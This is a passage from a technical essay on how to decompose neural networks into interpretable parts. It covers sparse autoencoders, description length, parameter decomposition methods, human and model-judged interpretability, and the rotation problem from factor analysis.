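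- The shortest code is in between, with latents that look like pen strokes, each of which could belong to several digits.

This is encouraging, because a person would probably name strokes as the parts of a digit, and nothing in the calculation refers to strokes. But the latents were identified as strokes by eye, from a sample. The total also leaves out the decoder, which would count further against the widest SAEs. Strokes are a natural answer partly because people make digits out of strokes, and we have no such knowledge about the activations of a language model. For language models, the paper offers only the GPT-2 arithmetic.

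The procedure also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training many SAEs to find the best one. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the code length to the training loss instead, but had not done so.

### When a pair of features should have its own latent

An efficient code makes common messages short. If a latent is on for a share $p$ of inputs and always has the same strength when it is on, the average cost of sending its state is its *entropy*:

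$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2 (1-p).$$

A latent that is on for 10% of inputs takes 0.469 bits per input to encode. This is less than one bit because the sender can describe long runs of "off" with one short message.

Entropy can change under an invertible change of basis, unlike the cruder count of 768 × 7. For example, suppose two independent features, X and Y, are each present on 10% of inputs with strength 1. With one latent for each, the code takes 0.938 bits per input. The basis from the blueness example, with one latent for X + Y and one for X − Y, still gives an exact reconstruction. But X + Y takes the values 0, 1 and 2, X − Y takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and the total rises to 1.618 bits because the mixed latents share information, which is sent twice.

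The same calculation applies to feature splitting, in which an SAE adds a third latent for "X and Y together" and lowers L0 by doing so. Ayonrinde and colleagues set out the formulas. Without splitting, the code costs $H(p_X) + H(p_Y)$. With splitting, there are three latents that are never on together, for X alone, Y alone and both, and the code costs the sum of their three entropies. For features that are each present on 10% of inputs:

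| Share of inputs with both | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

L0 falls in both rows, but the code gets shorter only when the features usually occur together. For independent features, no code can use fewer than 0.938 bits, so a third latent can't shorten the code. When the features occur together on 8% of inputs, two separate latents encode nearly the same event twice.

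However, even a weak correlation is enough for the third latent to shorten the code. When each feature is present on 10% of inputs, this happens once they occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of less than 0.2. For rare features, the formulas reduce to the rule that the third latent shortens the code once the pair occurs together more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as often as chance. Related concepts, like "French" and "wine", must often pass that test. Description length is therefore a weaker defence against splitting than the example with independent features suggests.

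The bits needed to describe the extra direction slow this splitting but don't stop it. If X and Y are each present on 1% of inputs and together on 0.1%, the third latent saves 0.002 bits per input. In GPT-2 its direction takes 5,376 bits to describe, so adding the latent shortens the total description after about 2.7 million tokens. Researchers typically train SAEs on far more text than that. The right amount of splitting therefore depends on how much data the researcher decides to send, and it seems odd for the true parts of a network to depend on that.

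### Splitting the weights instead

Unlike activations, a network's weights don't depend on the data, so any set of pieces can be made exactly faithful by adding a last piece equal to the weights minus the sum of the others. The difficulty is in meeting the other two requirements, that the network need few pieces on any one input and that each piece be simple.

Braun and colleagues derive these from description length in their method, *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (APD). The message now says which pieces of the weights the network uses on a given input. To measure the size of a piece, they use its *rank*. A rank-one matrix reads a single direction from its input and writes a single direction to its output, and the rank of any matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. With $C$ pieces, and $\alpha$ bits for each strength, the description length for an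 input $x$ is

$$\sum_{\text{pieces used on } x} \left(\alpha \cdot \text{rank} + \log_2 C\right),$$

where the rank adds up over all of the network's weight matrices. It is the SAE formula again, except that a piece of rank 3 has three strengths but needs only one name.

APD approximates this with three training losses:

- *Faithfulness* is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces.
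- *Minimality* asks that a few pieces be enough for any one input. APD estimates from gradients how much each piece matters to the output, keeps the highest-scoring ones, runs the network with only those, and penalises any difference from the original output.
- *Simplicity* penalises the pieces in use for having a high rank, through a smoother quantity that gradient descent can reduce.

Each trivial decomposition fails on faithfulness, minimality or simplicity. Setting every weight to zero fails on faithfulness. One piece per neuron fails on minimality, because the network uses many neurons on any input and the message naming them is long. A single piece for the whole network is faithful and minimal, since naming the only piece takes no bits, but it fails on simplicity because its rank is very high.

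Between these extremes, the formula says when two rank-one pieces should be one. As separate pieces they cost $2\alpha + 2\log_2 C$ bits on an input that uses both, and as a merged piece only $2\alpha + \log_2 C$. But the merged piece costs $2\alpha$ even when the network needs only half of it. Merging therefore shortens the description if

$$\frac{\text{inputs that use both pieces}}{\text{inputs that use exactly one}} > \frac{\alpha}{\log_2 C}.$$

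With 1,024 pieces and 7 bits per strength, the threshold is 0.7. If $\alpha$ were zero, everything would merge into the original network, and if it were very large, every piece would have rank one. Braun and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a setting that controls the resolution of the decomposition. In the friend story, $\alpha$ was a measurable number of bits, but in practice the researcher chooses it.

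A trivial decomposition can satisfy a loose definition of minimality. Suppose someone trains a separate expert network for each kind of input, with no regard to how the original network works, and adds a last piece equal to the original weights minus all the experts. The pieces add up exactly, and on each input a single expert gives the right output. To exclude this, Braun and colleagues count pieces as unused only if they can be switched off partly or completely, in any combination, without changing the output. The experts fail this test because the network gives wrong answers when one unused expert is left on and the piece that cancels it is removed. APD relies on the gradient estimates instead of testing this directly, which would take far too many runs.

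### Toy networks with known parts

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks whose parts they believed they knew.

The first test was the 2022 toy model of superposition, which compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs all five. Its weight matrix has one column for each input, and each column is used only when its input is present, so the correct pieces are the five columns. Standard matrix factorisations could find at most two pieces, because the matrix has rank two. APD found all five in almost exactly the right directions, but about 11% too short, and it needed a special adjustment and a good deal of tuning. A larger version, which compresses 40 inputs into ten numbers, gave similar results more easily.

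The second network had to compute $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so it had to spread each function over several neurons. APD found a piece for each of the 100 functions. When the researchers switched off a random half of the pieces, the output hardly changed if they kept the pieces for the inputs that were present, but the error was large if they switched those off too. However, some pieces also contained part of a second function.

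The third network did the same task with its 50 neurons divided between two layers. APD found pieces that spanned both layers without being given any information about where to look, but more of these pieces mixed two functions.

The original APD can't scale much beyond this, because each piece is as large as the whole network and the method works only if the researcher guesses the right number of pieces per input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed both obstacles. SPD uses rank-one pieces within single matrices, to be grouped later, and trains a small network for each piece to predict how far it can be turned down on a given input. During training, SPD turns down the apparently unnecessary pieces by random amounts and penalises any change in the output, so a set of pieces that works only when all the unused ones are exactly off will eventually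 fail.

The table compares how well the two methods recovered the columns in the first toy network. Similarity is the cosine between the true and recovered directions, and relative length is the length of the recovered column divided by the length of the true one. A perfect method would score 1 on both.

| Network | APD similarity | APD relative length | SPD similarity | SPD relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
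| 5 inputs, 2 numbers | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 numbers | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested SPD for feature splitting. In the middle of the first toy network, they inserted a matrix that copies its two inputs. A transcoder can describe such a copy with more and more specific latents, as many as it has room for. SPD had room for 20 pieces and used two, the minimum for a matrix of rank two. APD failed on this network.

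SPD and APD gave different decompositions of the second toy network, which has one matrix leading into the neurons and another leading out. Both methods split the first matrix into 100 pieces, one for each function. APD also split the second into 100 pieces, but SPD found a single rank-50 piece that is used on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues, two of whom had led the APD work, now think APD's answer was wrong because of a poor choice of the number of active pieces. They had not been sure beforehand which answer was right, so the toy network couldn't settle the disagreement.

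Under the formula, 100 small pieces give the shorter description whenever few inputs are present, because a piece of rank 50 adds at least $50\alpha$ bits every time. The argument for the large piece is that the shorter description is less accurate. When the researchers raised the penalty on active pieces, SPD also split the second matrix into about 100 pieces, and the network's output got clearly worse. The correct number of pieces here depends on how much error one tolerates.

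### From toy networks to a language model

Christensen and Smith extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). They first trained a two-layer model to find an earlier occurrence of a marker in a sequence and copy the token that came after it. The task takes two steps of attention, and SPD recovered both. It found a single piece in each of five of the six matrices they examined, and 11 pieces in the sixth, which carries the identity of the token to be copied. About five of those 11 were active at a time. It is plausible that this matrix needs several pieces, because one direction can't easily distinguish 128 different tokens.

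They also decomposed GPT-2 on just two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. The two sentences used 96 pieces in total. Removing the directions of the pieces that were active only on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant" made the model much less likely to answer "basketball" and had little effect on "golf". This shows that the pieces have specific effects, but it is weak evidence that they are parts of GPT-2, because two sentences barely constrain the rest of the model. Christensen and Smith warn that a decomposition based on so little data can add new computations to the pieces it doesn't need, and they added a loss to prevent this.

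In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole language model, a small one they had trained themselves, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), tries random combinations of unused pieces, and also searches for the combinations that do the most damage and trains against them. The difference between each weight matrix and the sum of its pieces goes into a remainder, so faithfulness to the weights is exact by construction. The remainder must also be unnecessary on every input.

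The method started with 38,912 rank-one pieces for 24 weight matrices and ended with about 10,000 in use, of which an average of 205 were necessary at any one token. Under the APD formula, with 7 bits for each piece's strength and 13.3 bits to identify it among the 10,000, the 205 pieces take roughly 205 × (7 + 13.3), or about 4,200 bits per token. Treated as a single piece, the same 24 matrices have a total rank of up to 18,432 and take about 129,000 bits. The decomposition's description is therefore about 30 times shorter than that of the undivided network.

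The short description is also less accurate. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the pieces running and only the remainder missing, and 2.94 with only the necessary pieces. The original model had a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the short description leaves out much of what the model learned after that point.

The adversarial test is harsher. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original's when an optimiser chose the worst combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces. The measure is zero for identical predictions and about 67 if all the weights are zero. It was 0.8 after 20 steps of optimisation, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320 steps, so the pieces are unnecessary only within limits. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable anyway. This is reasonable because a network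 with superposition always has some interference that an optimiser could add up, but it means the test can't clearly distinguish interference from a missing mechanism.

The result on splitting is better. Four versions, trained with between half and four times the original number of available pieces, each used about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces (by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000 above). By contrast, transcoders given more latents used nearly all of them. Among methods that have been applied to language models, this is the best evidence that a criterion, rather than the researcher, can determine the number of parts, although the researcher still sets the weights of the five losses.

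One of these losses doesn't come from description length. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a construction with 64 rank-one circuits, only one of which is active at a time. Each group of eight adds up to a rank-one matrix, so eight merged pieces are just as simple and minimal as 64 separate ones, and naming the active piece takes 3 bits instead of 6. The shorter description therefore combines eight unrelated circuits in each piece. There were signs of this in practice, as some pieces appeared to serve two unrelated purposes.

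To prevent this, VPD adds a penalty that is larger per use for pieces the network uses more often. An efficient code does the opposite, giving the most common pieces the shortest names. The team isn't confident that this penalty is the best choice, but the need for one is evidence that the second requirement involves more than description length, because in this construction the shortest accurate description has the wrong parts.

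### The choice of coding language

The main objection to description length is that a message's length depends on the code, which the sender and the friend have to agree on first. If they agree that a single 1 stands for all of GPT-2's weights, the undivided network has a one-bit description. The choice among much more sensible codes also changes which decomposition has the shortest description.

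Ayonrinde and colleagues give an example where 10% of inputs contain an animal and 5% contain a bird, which is also an animal. An SAE could have an "animal" latent and a "bird" latent that are both active whenever there is a bird. With absorption, the "animal" latent would instead fire only for animals that aren't birds. The researcher can encode the two latents independently, or use a code that includes information about birds only when there is an animal.

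| Latents | Code | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| "animal" and "bird" | independent | 0.755 |
| "animal except birds" and "bird" | independent | 0.573 |
| "animal" and "bird" | "bird" only if "animal" | 0.569 |

The misleading latents have a much shorter description than the natural latents under the independent code, but a slightly longer one under the code that follows the hierarchy. The misleading latents always have lower L0. A researcher can therefore avoid absorption by using the right code, but only by knowing or guessing which concepts contain which.

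For weights, the code depends on the architecture, because the rank of a matrix is defined only once we know where each layer begins and ends. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may give a computation a longer description if it is spread over several layers than if essentially the same computation happens in one. They would prefer a measure that ignores such differences, and tentatively suggest basing one on the *local learning coefficient*, which measures how freely the weights can vary without making the network perform worse. The network's behaviour would then determine the code, but nobody has yet shown that the coefficient works for this purpose.

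Comparisons between methods have the same problem. A VPD piece affects one weight matrix, while a latent in some transcoders writes to several layers at once. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted in three ways: by active parts per matrix, by active parts needed for each layer's output, and by active parameters. VPD balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders on all three measures. The advantage disappeared when they trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, so the training objective mattered more here than the way of counting.

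The standard theoretical reply is that the choice of language matters only up to a constant. If $U$ and $V$ are programming languages that can each express any computation, and $K_U(x)$ and $K_V(x)$ are the lengths of the shortest programs that produce the data $x$, then

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of a program in $U$ that runs programs written in $V$. Since $c$ doesn't depend on the data, it shrinks to nothing per token as the data grows. This would settle the animal example, because the sender could write the better code into the message once and use it from then on.

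The theorem applies only if the message can be any program, and in that case the sender can do much better than an SAE by sending GPT-2 itself. Its weights, about 124 million of them, take 2 billion bits at 16 bits each, but the sender needs to send them only once. After that, the sender transmits the text at 15.6 bits per token, about a hundredth of the SAE's 1,405 bits, and the friend runs the network to get every activation vector exactly. The friend gets an excellent description of the activations but learns nothing about how GPT-2 works. Allowing every language removes the arbitrary choice, but it makes the undivided network the best explanation again.

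In practice, researchers can agree on a restricted code and compare decompositions only within it, much as people agree on units. This is enough for large differences. The SAE's advantage of almost four to one over GPT-2's neurons would hold under most reasonable changes to the number of bits per strength, at least if the errors were comparable. But small differences, such as 0.569 against 0.573 bits for the animals, should not decide what the parts of a network are.

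Restricting the decoder to be linear rules out sending GPT-2 and the text, but it makes the message longer, so we can't justify the restriction by description length. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify it by interpretability, because a person can study the latents of a linear decoder one at a time.

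## Human interpretability as the second requirement

If interpretability is the reason for insisting on a linear decoder, it may be simpler to require interpretability directly and call a decomposition good when it is faithful and people can understand its parts. This requirement is attractive because people are the ones who use decompositions, but interpretability is hard to measure.

### Asking people

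The simplest way to measure interpretability is to show someone examples and ask for a rating. In a 2023 Anthropic study, one author rated 162 parts of a language model, some neurons and some learned latents, and found the latents much more interpretable. The sample was small, only one person rated it, and there are no correct ratings to check the results against.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used a task that has a correct answer. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit on the right of the screen and nine contrasting images on the left. They then had to pick which of two new images in the middle shared a pattern with the right-hand set. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. People should do much better than that if the unit responds to a single visible pattern, but the choice is harder if it responds to several unrelated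 things.

The team ran three experiments on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, with 481 participants and 16,835 responses. In each network they tested 80 neurons, each paired with one direction from a learned dictionary. People did consistently better with the dictionary directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 scored as more interpretable than VGG16 only when the test used dictionary directions.

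However, these directions don't form a faithful decomposition. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most, fitted a dictionary of ten directions to the layer's activations on those images, and kept only the direction that was most often the strongest. The experiments are good evidence that a layer contains directions that are easier to interpret than its neurons, but they don't test whether a complete set of such directions would reproduce the layer.

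### Neurons against principal components in AlexNet

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares two bases for AlexNet's activations, the neurons and the principal components. Both describe every activation vector exactly when all their parts are kept. Dey's team writes that the most complete explanation of a layer would be its equation, but that this explanation is hard to interpret. The argument against relying on faithfulness alone starts from much the same observation.

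Each neuron or principal component had a row of images visualising points along its direction. Twenty-two participants saw two versions of each row, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and judged which version changed coherently from left to right. In every layer, they were right more often on average for principal components than for neurons, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

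This is direct evidence that people can tell apart two bases that are both perfectly faithful. In the earlier AlexNet experiment from *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the neurons matched far more concepts than a random rotation did. A rotation chosen to follow the variance seems to do better than the neurons, at least on the ordering task. But the task only shows that people can see a consistent change, and they may be unable to say what is changing. The highest-variance components also cover a wider range of activations, so their images may differ more from one end to the other and so be easier to order.

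Dey and colleagues measure a kind of faithfulness that applies when only some parts are kept. They call it completeness, but it differs from the completeness of a circuit. One of their two measures is the share of variance that the first $k$ parts explain, with parts ordered by variance. In the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components explain 80% of the variance, while it takes 2,782 neurons to explain the same share.

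By definition, the first $k$ principal components explain at least as much variance as any other $k$ perpendicular directions, including any $k$ neurons. For example, if two neurons always have equal activations, the first principal component explains 100% of the variance and either neuron explains 50%. The only informative result of the comparison is the size of the gap, which is large here.

The other measure removes parts one after another, again in order of variance, and tracks how quickly the network's accuracy on ImageNet falls. In most layers, removing the top principal components did more damage than removing the top neurons. This result was not guaranteed, so it is better evidence than the first measure. But removing 42 components also removes far more variance than removing 42 neurons, so we would expect more damage. It would be fairer to compare them after removing equal variance.

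The participants favoured the principal components, but the neurons would probably score better on sparsity, as measured by L0 on the activations after the ReLU. Many neurons are exactly zero on most images after a ReLU. For example, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examines a unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer whose activation was zero on 596,734 images. A principal component mixes all the neurons and is almost never exactly zero.

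The participants' preference doesn't make principal components the best basis either. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues built an artificial bank of 28 edge filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase. Principal components recovered frequency and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions that need not be perpendicular, found all three. The researchers judged these matches by eye, and warned that someone who expects to see an attribute is more likely to notice it. The 2025 study partly addresses this problem by using shuffled rows, where one answer is correct.

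### Asking a language model

The 2020 paper also gives the time needed to interpret one dimension as about two minutes. At that rate, a dictionary of 25,000 latents would take a person more than 800 hours. Researchers who study language models therefore usually have another language model do the work. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, describe the version in SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs:

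1. A judge model reads examples of a latent's activity and writes a description of what the latent responds to.
2. The judge then predicts, for each text in a held-out set, whether the latent fires on it.
3. The score is the share of predictions that are right.

Suppose the judge has described a latent as "names of fruit", and the held-out set has ten texts:

| Text | Latent fires | Judge predicts | Correct |
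|---|---|---|---|
| "She sliced an apple" | yes | yes | 1 |
| "Pears ripen in autumn" | yes | yes | 1 |
| "A bowl of cherries" | yes | yes | 1 |
| "Apple released a new phone" | yes | no | 0 |
| "He peeled an orange" | no | yes | 0 |
| Five texts with no fruit | no | no | 5 |

The score is 8/10, or 0.8. A judge who always answered "no" would get 0.6 on these texts. If the latent fired on only one of them, the same judge would get 0.9. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the latent fires in the test set.

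We also learn little from the score about the identity decomposition if we apply this definition literally. Almost every coordinate of the residual stream is non-zero on every input, so a judge given the description "always active" would make almost no mistakes, and the identity would score almost perfectly on interpretability as well as faithfulness. To avoid this, we have to count only activations above some threshold, as Bau and colleagues did when they used the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations.

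A longer description can also raise the score. The description "names of fruit except oranges, and the company Apple" gets all ten texts right. A full list of a polysemantic neuron's meanings would therefore score well, as it would in an intervention test. The judge usually writes short descriptions, which hides this problem, but the score does not penalize length.

For image networks, interpretability can be measured automatically without describing features in words. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) scores a direction, such as a neuron, principal component or sparse dictionary entry, by the average similarity between the images that activate it most. This takes little compute, but it ignores weaker activations, where Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were noticeably worse than transcoder latents.

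### Parts that people can understand separately

Instead of measuring understanding, one can look for a mathematical condition that makes it possible. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose independent additivity, which the discussion of sparsity used to exclude codes that pack a whole vector into one number. Write $z_i$ for the code with only latent $i$ switched on, so that the full code $z$ is the sum of the $z_i$, and let $e$ be the function that gives the explanation of a code. The condition is

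$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i).$$

If the explanations are vectors, the sum is ordinary addition. If they are descriptions in words, summing them roughly means putting the words together, as when "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" become "the big blue bouncy ball".

If each pair of active parts needed its own explanation, an SAE with 65 active latents would need 2,080 explanations for a single token, and the 768 neurons of GPT-2 would need 294,528.

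Any decomposition with a linear decoder satisfies independent additivity, including the identity and every invertible change of basis. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept this in their comparison of codes for GPT-2, where they describe the raw activations as a dense representation that "still satisfies independent additivity". Yet when they introduce the condition, they give dense neural activations as an example of parts that are too entangled to interpret.

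I think both statements are right, but about different kinds of explanation. In the blueness example, the two mixed latents, at 4 and 2, add up perfectly as vectors. They also add up as statements, because together they imply a blueness of 3 and one object, but the reader has to solve two equations to see this. Independent additivity ensures that the parts don't interact when the decoder combines them, but not that any part has a simple meaning, so it can't be the second requirement.

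### Whose understanding?

An obvious objection is that understanding depends on who is trying to understand. A biochemist may find a latent for a protein motif obvious, while most people would need a long explanation. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, accept this. They hold that the complexity of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities, and they split the cost of an explanation in two:

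$$\text{total cost} = \underbrace{L^{\text{rep}}}_{\text{describing the parts and their wiring}} + \underbrace{L^{\text{int}}}_{\text{relating the parts to human concepts}}.$$

The first term depends only on the network and its decomposition, while the second depends on the reader. A shorter decomposition is therefore an improvement only if it removes at least as many bits from the first term as it adds to the second.

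Suppose decomposition A takes 10,000 bits to describe and 3,000 to explain to anyone. Decomposition B takes 9,000 bits to describe, but 5,000 to explain to a layperson and 3,500 to explain to a specialist. A is better for the layperson, with a total of 13,000 bits against 14,000 for B, while B is better for the specialist, with 12,500 against 13,000 for A. The layperson and the specialist can therefore correctly prefer different decompositions.

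This relativity seems manageable to me. One can choose the readers in advance and test people like them, as Colin and Dey did. An automated score is also relative, since it measures what the language model used as the judge can predict. A better judge may raise the scores even though the decomposition is the same, so only scores from the same judge are comparable.

### Plausible stories

People can also find an explanation clear when it is false. The 2020 study of AlexNet units asked people whether synthetic images, each optimised to activate one unit strongly, looked like familiar objects. They said yes for 71.2% of the output-layer images and for a smaller share of the hidden-layer images. But a recognisable image did not mean that the unit responded selectively to that object, so a label based on the image alone could be clear but misleading.

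Explanations of whole algorithms can fail in the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task. Each team's explanation seemed valid, but the mechanisms they proposed contradicted each other.

Interpretability is the second requirement, and faithfulness is meant to catch false explanations. To do that, the faithfulness check has to cover the labels as well as the parts, because the neurons reproduce the network perfectly whether their labels are true or invented. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require the explanation of each component to be detailed enough to rebuild what that component does, to within a chosen tolerance. Describing a component as "a mathematical function" is true, but it fails this test because nobody could rebuild the component from it. A label that gives only one of a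 polysemantic neuron's meanings would also fail if the tolerance were tight enough.

### Readable parts and useful parts

Interpretability is difficult to train for. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that ratings by humans or language models aren't differentiable and are often expensive to collect, and they say this is why sparsity is the usual proxy. *Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) argues, more optimistically, that an automated measure would allow researchers to optimise networks for interpretability explicitly. That may work, but training against a measure also exposes its gaps. If the measure uses only the top activations, training could make the top examples more alike and leave the weaker activations as mixed as before.

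Parts that score well may also be of little use. Wang and colleagues tested this with 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE they computed the automated interpretability score described above and a steering score. For the steering score, they added a latent's direction to the residual stream while the model was generating text, and a language model rated the text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a latent gets a low score if it forces the word "cake" into every sentence and makes the text much less fluent.

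The interpretability and steering scores agreed only weakly, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. This coefficient is the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The more interpretable SAE was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, against 50% by chance. The association was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50). For the densest, it was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero.

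Wang and colleagues then chose latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by an average of 52.52% over the best earlier method of that kind. Among these latents, the correlation between steering and interpretability was about zero.

This is a problem for anyone who uses the automated score to find latents for steering. It is a weaker objection to requiring interpretability, because the automated score measures how well one can predict when a latent fires, while the steering score measures how the output changes when someone turns the latent up. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that its own evaluation covers only what makes a latent fire. A latent may have a clear trigger and almost no effect on the output. A complete test of understanding would require people to predict both the trigger and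 the effect, and a latent with no effect should then be labeled as having none.

High interpretability scores can also be too easy to achieve, since SAEs whose directions or activation patterns are held near random values score nearly as well as ordinary SAEs.

### A stand-in or the standard

One view is that we should optimise sparsity and code length as measures of simplicity, and that understanding will mostly follow. The other is that understanding is the standard, and these measures are good only as far as they lead to it.

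Gauderis and colleagues make the most careful case for the first view. They argue that a network that performs well has to exploit regularities in its task, and that people often understand the task through the same regularities. A compression that keeps the important behaviour should therefore isolate parts that people recognise. They prove that if a code ranks decompositions in the same order as the reader would, a shorter description in that code is always a better explanation in their sense, but they don't claim that any existing code does this. They call it a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of capable networks, though they cite several methods where compression has produced readable parts.

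The second view seems closer to how researchers reason in practice. Ayonrinde and colleagues found that the shortest code for handwritten digits used pen strokes, and they counted the fact that strokes are meaningful in favour of code length as a measure. When a shorter code merged unrelated circuits, Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty to prevent the merging. Both groups judged the measure by whether it gave sensible parts. In a companion paper on the philosophy of interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a zip file is shorter than the original data but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it better.

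*Evaluating Explanations* explains why simplicity can't be the whole standard. Simplicity is only one of several *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. It also comes in three forms. *Parsimony* is the number of entities an explanation posits, *conciseness* is its description length, and *complexity* is the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently. For GPT-2's activations, the neurons are more parsimonious than the SAE, since there are 768 neurons and 25,000 SAE latents, but the SAE is more concise. The shortest program that generates the activations is probably close to GPT-2 itself, run on the text.

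Several of the other virtues count against the identity for reasons unrelated to its length. *Precision* measures how much an explanation narrows down the data we should expect. The bare neurons exclude nothing, because one can write any activation vector in terms of them. The claim behind an SAE, that each activation vector lies close to a combination of a few directions from a fixed dictionary, excludes a great deal and could turn out to be false. The identity therefore does worse on *falsifiability* too. *Fruitfulness*, an explanation's success on data that were not available when it was devised, is harder to apply, because the neurons reconstruct new data perfectly but only by copying it.

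The virtues are less decisive once the neurons have labels, because labels make predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *hard to vary* if no small change to it would increase

$$\log(\text{accuracy}) - \text{complexity}.$$

This is meant to penalise patches added only to save a theory. Suppose a short label is 80% accurate at predicting whether a neuron fires. A label that listed every exception and was always right would save about 0.72 bits per text. If the exceptions took 50 bits to write down, the longer label would make up for its extra length after about 70 texts. With enough data, the complete list of a polysemantic neuron's meanings is therefore hard to vary, as well as accurate and falsifiable.

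The remaining objection to neurons is that labeling a whole layer of them may take more words than labeling a learned dictionary. In the framework of Gauderis and colleagues, the total length of the labels is part of the cost of interpretation. They observe that most recent work has reduced the cost of representation, while researchers have explored the cost of interpretation much less.

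## Whether a second requirement leaves only one decomposition

Ruling out the identity decomposition is not enough to identify the right one. A sparsity requirement, for example, could exclude the original neurons and still allow many decompositions that are equally faithful and sparse. Reporting any one of them as the parts of the network would be arbitrary.

### The rotation problem in factor analysis

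Psychologists ran into this problem long before anyone tried to interpret neural networks. In factor analysis, they explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities, or *factors*. Each test has a *loading* on each factor, which measures how strongly the factor influences the score. If $x$ is one person's list of scores, $f$ the person's factors and $\Lambda$ the table of loadings, then for any rotation $R$

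$$x = \Lambda f + \text{noise} = (\Lambda R)(R^\top f) + \text{noise}.$$

Rotated factors therefore fit the scores exactly as well as the original ones. The table gives two sets of made-up loadings that differ only by a 45-degree rotation.

| Test | Verbal | Mathematical | General | Maths over words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
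| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. Both sets of loadings give 0.64 for vocabulary and reading, and 0 for vocabulary and arithmetic. So test scores alone can't show whether people have separate verbal and mathematical abilities, or a general ability and a leaning towards one or the other.

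The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation with *simple structure*, in which each test depends on few factors and each factor leaves many tests unaffected. Here that rule picks the verbal and mathematical factors. Simple structure requires sparsity in the loadings (the counterpart of a decoder), whereas an SAE requires it in the strengths. The rule finds the real factors only if each influences few tests. If people had a general ability that affected every test, the rule would tend to hide it.

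### No unique answer without assumptions

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a much more general version of the rotation problem. If some unknown process turns independent factors $z$ into the data, and nothing restricts that process, then a method given only the data can't find a *disentangled* representation, one that keeps the factors separate.

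The proof uses a second set of factors, $f(z)$, each of which mixes all the original factors $z$. Both sets have the same distribution, and a suitably adjusted process generates exactly the same data from $f(z)$. One can build such an $f$ by stretching each original factor until its distribution is bell-shaped, rotating the stretched factors, and then undoing the stretching. The rotation doesn't change their joint distribution, because they are independent and bell-shaped with equal spread. A representation that separates one set of factors must therefore mix the other.

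*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinitely many samples. It also grants that real data may have structure the theorem ignores, and that this structure may favour the right factors in practice. The theorem covers only independent factors, though *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) expects a similar result for dependent ones.

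According to Locatello and colleagues, a method needs built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. An SAE assumes a linear decoder and sparse strengths, which rules out most choices of $f$. But this helps only if the activations are sparse combinations of fixed directions.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

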